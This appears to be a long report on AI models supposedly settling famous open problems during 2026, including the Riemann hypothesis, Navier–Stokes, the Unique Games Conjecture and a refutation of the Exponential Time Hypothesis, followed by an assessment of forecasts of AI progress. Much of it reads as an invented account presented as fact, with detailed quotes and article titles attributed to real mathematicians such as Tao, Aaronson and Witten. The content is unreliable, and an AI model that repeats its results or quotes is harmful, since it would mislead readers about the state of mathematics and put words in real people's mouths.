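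A lab can also decide not to look for ways to break encryption. AFP, citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, recently told researchers to stop using the company's models for this because a major breakthrough could "melt the internet". That reduces the risk of a leak, but other labs and governments can run the same searches.

It also has a scientific drawback. The MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a member of the CIRG, told NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that only attacks by the best AI models would make people trust cryptography more. Green had argued in July that the timing could hardly be better, since the world is still choosing its new algorithms. Confidence in lattice encryption, like confidence in encryption based on factoring, rests mostly on failed attacks. AI could now add many more,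 but only if the labs try them and publish what they tried.

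## Which famous open problems did AI solve in 2026, and who had expected it?

Open problems in mathematics, like encryption methods, are considered hard mainly because years of attempts have failed. Between 20 May and 20 November 2026, AI models solved several of the most famous open problems, including two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Specialists had often said whether they believed a conjecture, but few had predicted when it would be settled, and most of those who had expected it to take longer.

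| Date in 2026 | Problem | Open for | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance problem | 80 years | Erdős's conjecture is false |
| 20 July | Jacobian conjecture | 87 years | False in three or more dimensions |
| 1 August | Quantum parallel repetition | At least 10 years | The chance of winning every round falls exponentially |
| 1 August | Approximating the closest lattice vector | At least 10 years | Hard even for much rougher approximations than before |
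| 8 September | Navier–Stokes problem | 26 years as a prize problem | The equations can break down |
| 6 October | Unique Games Conjecture | 24 years | True |
| 6 October | L = BPL | Decades | True |
| 26 October | Exponential Time Hypothesis | 27 years | False |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | 167 years | True |

### Pairs of points one unit apart

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A hundred points spaced one unit apart give 99 such pairs in a row and 180 in a 10 × 10 grid. A large grid gives more pairs if its points are spaced one-fifth of a unit apart. Most points then have 12 others exactly one unit away instead of 4, because a point is 5 steps away if it lies 5 steps along a row or column, or 3 steps in one direction and 4 in the other (3² + 4² = 5²).

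Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than such grids, meaning that the number of pairs could grow no faster than n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. An unreleased OpenAI model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, a forum thread started by tedsanders, quotes this statement and notes that the original proof gives no value for δ. If δ were 0.01, doubling the number of partners per point would take 2¹⁰⁰ times as many points, so nobody could see the improvement in a drawing.

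Mathematicians had generally believed Erdős's conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The model disproved it with tools from algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Nine mathematicians vouched for the proof in a companion paper and gave a streamlined version. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation. People improved the result within weeks, and four of them used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

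Seven months earlier, an OpenAI manager had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of these problems, replied that the model had only found published solutions he had missed. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, thought AI was most immediately useful for tasks such as searching the literature, not for solving the hardest problems. In January 2026 Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto put the models at "about the level of a contest problem", according to an essay by Alberto (2026). Both were reasonable descriptions of AI at the time, but they were out of date within months.

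In May Bloom forecast that the coming months and years would bring "similar successes in many other areas of mathematics". On 10 July a publicly available OpenAI model took about an hour to prove the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old statement about loops in networks. Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that Claude Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture says that if a map built from polynomials changes every volume by the same factor, another polynomial map can undo it. Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that the model had found its counterexample by brute force. The two-dimensional case is still open.

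### Ten results for $2,000

On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, all from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. Finding the solutions would have cost customers about $2,000 in computing, according to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean.

One result concerns games in which two players answer questions without communicating, and can sometimes do better by sharing entangled particles. Suppose their best strategy wins 90% of rounds. If they play 100 rounds one after another, they win them all with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. In parallel repetition, they receive all 100 questions at once, so an answer in one round can depend on the questions in the others, which sometimes improves their chance of winning every round. In one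 known game, players without entanglement can win a single round at most half the time, but they can also win both of two simultaneous rounds half the time.

In the 1990s Ran Raz proved that for players without entanglement, the chance of winning every round still falls exponentially as the number of rounds grows. Henry Yuen spent a couple of years as a graduate student trying to prove the same for players who share entanglement. In 2016 he proved that their chance falls at least polynomially, a much weaker guarantee. A chance that fell as 1/n, for example, would be 1 in 100 for 100 rounds. OpenAI's model proved that the chance falls exponentially for players who share entanglement too.

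Yuen (2026) described his reaction the next day in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. He had always intended to return to the problem, and a month earlier he had tried GPT-5.5 on it without much success. He was gratified that the new proof started where his own paper stopped. It then used techniques that he thought operator theorists probably knew between them, but he couldn't see why anyone would have thought of combining them this way, and an hour of questioning ChatGPT didn't help. "Yes, there's a Lean proof," he wrote. "But that doesn't give me any understanding." He was in awe and hoped to learn more from AI, but he also wondered what he would do once it had answered the handful of problems he had thought about for 15 years.

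Another result concerns lattices, the grids of points behind much of the new encryption. Computer scientists already knew that finding the grid point closest to a given spot is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would yield efficient methods for every problem in NP. They had also proved that the problem remains NP-hard when the answer may be slightly farther away than the closest point. The August proof extends this to answers that are farther away by a factor that grows as a fixed power of the number of dimensions. This strengthens the case that lattice problems are hard, but it doesn't prove that lattice encryption is secure. The encryption relies on even rougher approximations being hard to find, and specialists have good reasons to doubt that finding those is NP-hard.

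Some mathematicians thought OpenAI had exaggerated when it said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University objects that the proof on packing spheres in high dimensions depends on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016. A celebrated result in group theory combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. OpenAI later corrected its wording.

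Readers of Scott Aaronson's blog made a similar complaint about a third result, a lower bound on the work needed to compute a quantity called the permanent. They said the proof used a well-known method that any specialist would have tried first. Aaronson replied in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that, if so, it was strange that the bound had not moved for decades. Both sides may be right. Some problems stay open because nobody tries the right combination of known ideas, so how long they stay open is a poor measure of how hard they are.

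In August, several people also made confident statements about what would come next. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that Astra had failed at other major problems, apparently including Millennium problems, though he added "yet". Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, judged AI "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Aaronson, by contrast, called 2026 "pretty clearly the last year" of mathematical research as people had known it. Nobody can score his statement exactly, but of the three it best fits the months that followed.

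### Can a fluid reach infinite speed?

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. The prize problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or whether the equations can break down, for instance by giving an infinite speed after a finite time. A much simpler equation shows how that can happen. If a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x², then x = 1/(1 − t), which reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 100 at t = 0.99, and becomes infinite at t = 1. If x grew at the rate x, it would grow exponentially but always stay finite. In a fluid, motion can amplify itself while friction smooths it out, and mathematicians could not tell whether friction always prevents a breakdown.

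On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. This was only the second Millennium problem to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The official problem allows a smooth outside force to push the fluid, as Quanta Magazine explains.

It is harder to say how much people contributed. Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted related results that he and Alpöge obtained by following a programme of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Rumours about the origins of OpenAI's proof were already circulating, and the company denied all allegations. OpenAI had formalised its whole result in Lean. Buckmaster had Lean proofs of three results and held back a fourth until its check finished, according to Computational Complexity (2026).

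On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster published a stronger, 79-page proof that a calm fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* noted that they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

The closest forecast came from Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, a written version of a lecture he gave on the day of the announcement. He says he had been telling people since January that Google DeepMind would solve the problem by the end of the year, because leading experts on fluids were working with the company. The problem was solved in that time, but by a different company. This is his own later account, so it is weaker evidence than a published prediction.

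### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that a single model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, so it solved roughly one in eleven. Each solution took about three hours of computing. OpenAI had not checked everything in Lean, and it withdrew three manuscripts that lacked this check. Yang-Hui He describes general agreement that the papers range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong.

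One of the most important results for computer science was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Suppose a couple is seating wedding guests at three tables. Each request involves two guests, and seating one leaves exactly one choice of table for the other. Ben wants the table after Ana's, and Cleo wants the table after Ben's, with table 1 following table 3. Ana wants to sit with Cleo. If Ana sits at table 1, Ben goes to table 2 and Cleo to table 3, so Ana isn't with Cleo. The same conflict arises if Ana starts at another table, so the couple can grant at most two of the three requests.

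If all the requests are compatible, finding a plan is easy even for a huge wedding. The couple puts one guest at table 1 and follows the requests from guest to guest. If that leads to a contradiction, they start again with the same guest at table 2, and so on. But if even 1% of the requests conflict with the rest, this method fails. A chain of 100 requests avoids all the bad ones only about 37% of the time, and nobody knows in advance which those are.

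Khot conjectured that, with enough tables, it is NP-hard even to tell a wedding where the couple can grant 99% of the requests from one where they can grant at most 1%. He conjectured the same for any other pair of percentages, however close to 100 and 0. Seating guests at random among 1,000 tables grants about 0.1% of requests. So even when a nearly perfect plan exists, an efficient program may not find one much better than random.

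The conjecture matters because computer scientists had shown that many other problems would be just as hard if it were true. One is to split the people in a network into two groups so that as many friendships as possible run between the groups. A random split puts half of all the friendships between the groups on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found an efficient algorithm that guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number. Until October, computer scientists had proved only that guaranteeing more than 94.1% is NP-hard, so a better algorithm was still possible. It follows from Khot's conjecture that guaranteeing even 88% is NP-hard.

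Another example is placing guards on street corners so that every street has a guard at one end or the other. A simple method is to pick an unguarded street, put guards at both ends, and repeat. Any solution needs at least one guard on each street picked, so this method uses at most twice the smallest possible number. Guaranteeing at most 1.99 times the smallest number is now known to be NP-hard. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explains that a proof of the conjecture would identify the best algorithm for every problem in which one tries to satisfy as many constraints as possible.

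Unless P equals NP, these limits apply to every future AI that runs on a classical computer, and they probably apply to quantum computers too. But they only limit what a program can guarantee for every input, so a program could still do much better on real networks and street maps.

Specialists had long disagreed about whether the conjecture was true. In 2018 Dor Minzer said that some people had thought somebody would eventually refute it. That year he and his colleagues proved a version in which the couple can grant only half of the requests, instead of nearly all. Boaz Barak of Harvard, until then a prominent doubter, called this "very strong evidence" for the full conjecture. He was right, though neither he nor Minzer said when a proof would come or mentioned AI.

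Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. He reported that she thinks the AI's proof uses a completely new construction. OpenAI also released the proof in Lean.

The October release also settled an open question about computers with very little memory by proving that L equals BPL. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input size, which is enough to keep track of a few positions in the data. BPL contains the problems it can solve with that much memory if it can also use random numbers and is allowed a small chance of error. For example, one can find out whether two places in a maze are connected by wandering at random for long enough, remembering only the current position and the number of steps. In the 2000s Omer Reingold showed how to do this without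 randomness. OpenAI's proof extends his result to every problem in BPL. Most complexity theorists had expected L to equal BPL, just as they expect P to equal BPP, the corresponding statement about running time.

They did not expect OpenAI to announce, on 26 October, an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve. The announcement came within three weeks of AI confirming another supposed limit on computers. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes the hypothesis as widely believed. OpenAI published a Lean proof and asked a group that includes Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose the hypothesis in 1999, to verify and explain it.

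### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly ½. The larger the real part of a zero, the further the number of primes can be from the estimate given by a smooth formula. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes below 10¹⁰⁰. If Riemann was right, the formula's estimate of that number is off by less than 10⁵¹. If zeros could have real parts of up to 0.9, it could be off by something like 10⁹⁰.

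AI reached the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in three steps. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the share of zeros proven to obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros in a strip to the right of Riemann's line. The number theorist Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who had done this would have won an instant Fields Medal. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis.

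Alpöge chose the approach, steering the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps that he had not yet mastered.

He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. He also mentioned an explanation of more than 250,000 pages, but later said this was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step against basic axioms. Programmers have written kernels in several languages because a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Several independent checkers accepted the proof within a day. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid argument, according to Mint's *Two separate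 maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement written at the top, so people must still check that it is the right one. The reviewers found that it matched the definition of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's public library. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. The code also proves the hypothesis for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not for every function mathematicians would like to cover. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, because its rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny.

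Alessandro Maria Masullo may have come close to proving the Riemann hypothesis without AI at the same time. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford revealed that Masullo had drafted a 900-page proof. The draft still has substantial gaps, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. If Masullo fills them, the Riemann hypothesis will no longer be a good example of a problem that only AI could solve in 2026.

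Tao had made the clearest forecast. In March 2026 he said in an interview that mathematicians were "pretty sure" the hypothesis would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. He later suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. That date was 24 years too late, but he may still be right about what a proof would need, since mathematicians have only begun to understand how this one works. Superforecasters and prediction markets also thought a proof in 2026 was unlikely.

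### Who expected progress this fast?

In 2020 the AI researcher Christian Szegedy noted that computers had overtaken people at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s, and extrapolated that they would do so at proving theorems by 2030. Yang-Hui He recalls that he and his colleagues took this for a joke, since it rested on two data points, but he now thinks it was too conservative. AI still fails at most open problems, but so do people, and by the end of 2026 Szegedy's forecast looks right, if several years too cautious. Even so, two board games gave no particular reason to expect theorem proving next, or by 2030.

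Others came closer in passing. Alberto, who is not a mathematician, assumed in August that one of Astra's successors would prove the Riemann hypothesis "next year", but the proof came sooner. In *The Rising Sea*, a fictional scenario, a DeepMind model proves the abc conjecture, another famous problem about whole numbers, in a million lines of Lean in early 2026. The story anticipated the form of the Riemann proof and came within a year of its date, but it involved a different problem and company.

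### Theories, questions and explanations

Many mathematicians now say that their work includes building theories, or systems of concepts that explain why statements are true, as well as settling conjectures. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* gives the example of negative numbers, without which nobody could subtract three from two. Many researchers had assumed that the Riemann hypothesis would require a new theory. James Maynard of Oxford said in November that it was too early to tell how much of the proof was new theory and how much used existing techniques.

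So far the evidence is mixed. Maynard's colleague Jonathan Keating noted that experts had found many familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof, combined in a way nobody had managed before. At first glance he thought the full proof used "completely different ingredients". Moshkovitz's comment on the Unique Games proof also counts against the view that AI only rearranges what people have already done. But it takes time to find out whether a proof contains a theory that helps people with many problems or a new construction that solves just one. In physics, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (chunks of text) without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity, according to Defector.

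Mathematicians also say that AI doesn't yet pose good questions. Yang-Hui He and his colleagues devised a test of this, the Birch Test, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. To pass, an AI must produce, without human steering, a conjecture that is precise enough to state and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. In November, Yang-Hui He wrote that he knew of no major conjecture that had passed. The closest was a pattern in data on elliptic curves that he and three colleagues found with AI in the early 2020s. Number theorists are still working on it, but it didn't pass because people had guided the search.

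Brown's remark in August that Astra was not posing interesting new conjectures has stayed true for longer than his remark about the problems it couldn't solve. Colleagues of He disagree about whether AI will come to pose such conjectures. Some think it can never be creative enough, but He is neutral because solving open problems already takes creativity.

A third complaint is that AI doesn't explain its proofs. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must give people understanding, and that the AI proofs have not done so. The complaint is already partly out of date. Experts had worked through the quasi-Riemann proof by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). By early December people had cut the Riemann proof from 17 million lines to 300,000 or fewer, and some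 Fields medallists were starting to understand it. But people did most of the explaining, and Yuen complained that the most interesting idea in the parallel repetition proof was deep in the paper and barely explained.

A new prediction by Edward Witten, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in New Jersey, will test how far AI depends on earlier human work. It concerns another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills equations that physicists use to describe subatomic particles. In October OpenAI announced a proof of the first half, that the theory is mathematically sound, and on 10 November a committee of five physicists accepted it. The proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s, and Witten believes that ten people like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s. The second half is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles, and Witten knows of no comparable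 work to start from. "At the risk of possibly sounding foolish," he said in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, "my guess is that it's pretty far off."

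## How accurate were numerical forecasts of AI progress?

Witten gave no date or probability for his guess about the Yang–Mills problem, so nobody can score it exactly. Since 2022 several organisations have collected numerical forecasts of AI progress with deadlines. Forecasts made several years ahead greatly underestimated how good AI would become at mathematics. One-year forecasts were often close, and some were too high.

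### A tournament in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends. By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the questions under rules fixed in advance. The institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

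Four of the 38 were about AI's test results. One was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the most prestigious contest for school students. The others were about the best scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened. The last two columns treat each result as a yes-or-no question.

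| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Brier score, superforecasters | Brier score, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The Brier score is a forecast's squared error, so lower is better. For Olympiad gold, the superforecasters' 2.3% gives (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gives (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84. The experts beat the superforecasters on every row, but answering 50% every time would have beaten both groups, with an average of 0.25. On a broader mix of questions, superforecasters average about 0.08, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*.

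Both groups were too optimistic about hydrogen production and carbon removal, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were at least 30 times the actual amount.

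A low forecast for the Olympiad looked reasonable in 2022. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers had celebrated when a model scored 55% on a test of basic word problems. Children aged nine to twelve scored 60% on the same test, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. In July 2025, experimental models, including one from Google, solved every Olympiad problem except the hardest.

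By then forecasters had largely caught up with AI progress. In March 2025, 15 people on the forecasting website Metaculus gave a median date of November 2025 for the question *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?*. The models that reached gold standard in July were not yet public, so they did not settle the question, but the forecast was far closer than those from 2022.

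### Millennium problems and the two-year rule

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a regular survey of 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organisations, which the institute began in June 2025. One question was how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. The median answer was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

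OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The 2027 question will still almost certainly resolve as "no". Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. Under the institute's two-year rule, a journal would have had to publish the solution by the end of 2025. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 mainly because of this rule.

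Someone who thought AI was hopeless at mathematics could also have answered 2% and received the same excellent score. The score measures how well people forecast the official answer, and in this case that is weak evidence of how well they forecast AI.

For 2030, when the rule matters less, Mayland gave 40%, about twice the median for either the experts or the panel's 60 superforecasters. The biggest influence on his forecast was a remark by Hassabis in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. Hassabis was nearly right about the timing, but the proof came from OpenAI rather than his company, about 20 months after the start of 2025.

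The 2030 question could still resolve either way. For a yes, a journal would have to publish one of the proofs by the end of 2028, and the Clay Institute would have to recognise it soon after the two-year wait that follows publication. The institute announced the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem it has recognised as solved, seven years after publication. Five specialists would also have to agree that AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have happened without AI.

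Metaculus had several questions on the same subject, and its rules are strict too. In November 2025, 230 forecasters gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem, on a question that isinlor (2020) had posted as *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*. The related questions had far fewer forecasters:

- 61 people gave a median date of September 2031 for the next solution by anyone.
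- 21 people gave December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis and September 2072 for P versus NP.
- About 20 people gave 2035 for a solution by an AI "operating independently", with the proof in a peer-reviewed journal.

The forecast date for the Riemann hypothesis was 33 years too late, unless the proof fails or takes decades to be recognized. The forecast for an independent AI, from Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), is harder to judge. Alpöge chose the approach for the Riemann proof, so a strict reader of the question might not count it.

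Forecasts from so few people can also be erratic. In July 2025, the play-money market Manifold had two nearly identical questions, both titled *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, with around 50 traders each. Traders put the chance of a solution from 2025 to 2029 at 31% on one and 55% on the other.

### How much does one surprise prove?

If the panel's question had been only about an announced proof, the median expert would have given 10% to something that happened well before the deadline. That alone would not show bad judgement, because events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of 20 unrelated events should expect about two to happen, and will look foolish to anyone who looks only at those two. The chance that none of the 20 happens is only 0.9²⁰, or 12%.

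If one forecaster gave an event a 10% chance, another gave it 50%, and it happened, that is a reason to trust the second forecaster somewhat more, because they gave it five times the probability. A long record of other forecasts could easily outweigh this evidence.

The 2022 tournament provides stronger evidence because all four AI results surprised both groups. If the results were unrelated, the chance of all four would be 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' numbers and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'. But the results were closely related, since better language models raised all the scores together. If the least likely result guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would be the same as the chance of that one result, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The true figures lie between these extremes. The superforecasters were probably too pessimistic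 about AI, but the four results are not independent evidence of that.

### FrontierMath, from 2% to 98%

The research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a test of new, unpublished mathematics problems, on 7 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write its 300 problems, which came in three tiers, from hard undergraduate or Olympiad questions in Tier 1 to research problems that a new doctoral student might meet in Tier 3. Terence Tao called some of them extremely difficult and thought AI might be unable to solve the hardest for several years, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems.

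OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the best score to about 24%, and in July 2025 Epoch added a harder Tier 4. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, typically by turning a few weeks of research into a question whose answer a computer can check. The best model scored about 5%. Epoch wrote on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

GPT-5 Pro reached 13% on Tier 4 that autumn, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in March 2026. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 and 87% on the first three tiers, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. It also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. That problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said earlier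 models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

Epoch then declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning that scores are too high for it to measure further progress. This took 14 months, rather than the decades predicted.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, so its models could have had an unfair advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found no sign of one on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't.

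Errors in the test matter more for judging the forecasts. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version because it had found errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If all 19 had the wrong official answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the old version. Some of the errors may have been harmless, so the highest possible score was probably higher. But scores from before and after June aren't directly comparable, and part of the rise that month may have come from the corrections.

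Even with that allowance, most forecasts were too low. The panel's median expert expected a score of 75% on the first three tiers by 2030, and only 23% of the experts expected 90% or more by then. The public's median forecast was 50%. Fable 5 passed both medians more than three years early. In May 2026, traders in the Manifold market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31* gave a score of 90% or more only a 4% chance by the end of the year. Astra scored above 90% four months later.

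The corrections may also have disrupted forecasting questions. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, a question with 143 forecasters that was due to resolve in September.

Epoch has since introduced a test made up of unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI systems 68 Erdős problems and a budget of $300 for each. The best system, Astra, solved two.

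### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI's progress over the year. It had recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter. Most had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

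| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
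| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but it was easier to make than the table suggests, because o3's score of 24% came out while the survey was open. The forecast was also partly lucky, since nobody knew how many of the problems were faulty. The models might well have scored higher on a corrected test, and the same forecast would then have looked too low.

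The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 7 points too high, although o3 had also raised the score on that test, to 71.7%. The group's forecasts for Cybench and revenue were too low, even though the group was unusually optimistic. Members who expected machines to overtake human workers by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

Other forecasters were too optimistic about the same year. In February 2025, the median forecast from 15 people on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) was 65.7%, which was 25 points too high. The median later fell to 42.4%, with 22 people forecasting. A separate group of 14 gave an 18% chance that a language model would reach 40% by mid-May 2025, which did not happen. On an older Metaculus question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the median forecast was 76.3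 and the result was 69.6. That group overestimated progress on MATH, whereas the 2022 tournament's participants had underestimated it.

Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved as "no". One listed reason for doubt was that about 10% of the problems were probably faulty, an estimate that proved much too low. AI passed 85% on the corrected version of the benchmark within six months after the deadline. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* used the same threshold with a deadline one year later. Traders there put the probability at 31% in November 2024 and 34% a year later.

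### Ajeya Cotra's ten predictions for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. In January 2026 she published predictions in five areas. For each area she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by December and a harder one she gave about 20%. On 13 August she scored all ten predictions in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol.

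| Area | Task given 80% | By 13 August | Task given 20% | By 13 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Play Slay the Spire 2 like a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not done |
| Organising | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
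| Designing games | A passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | An excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
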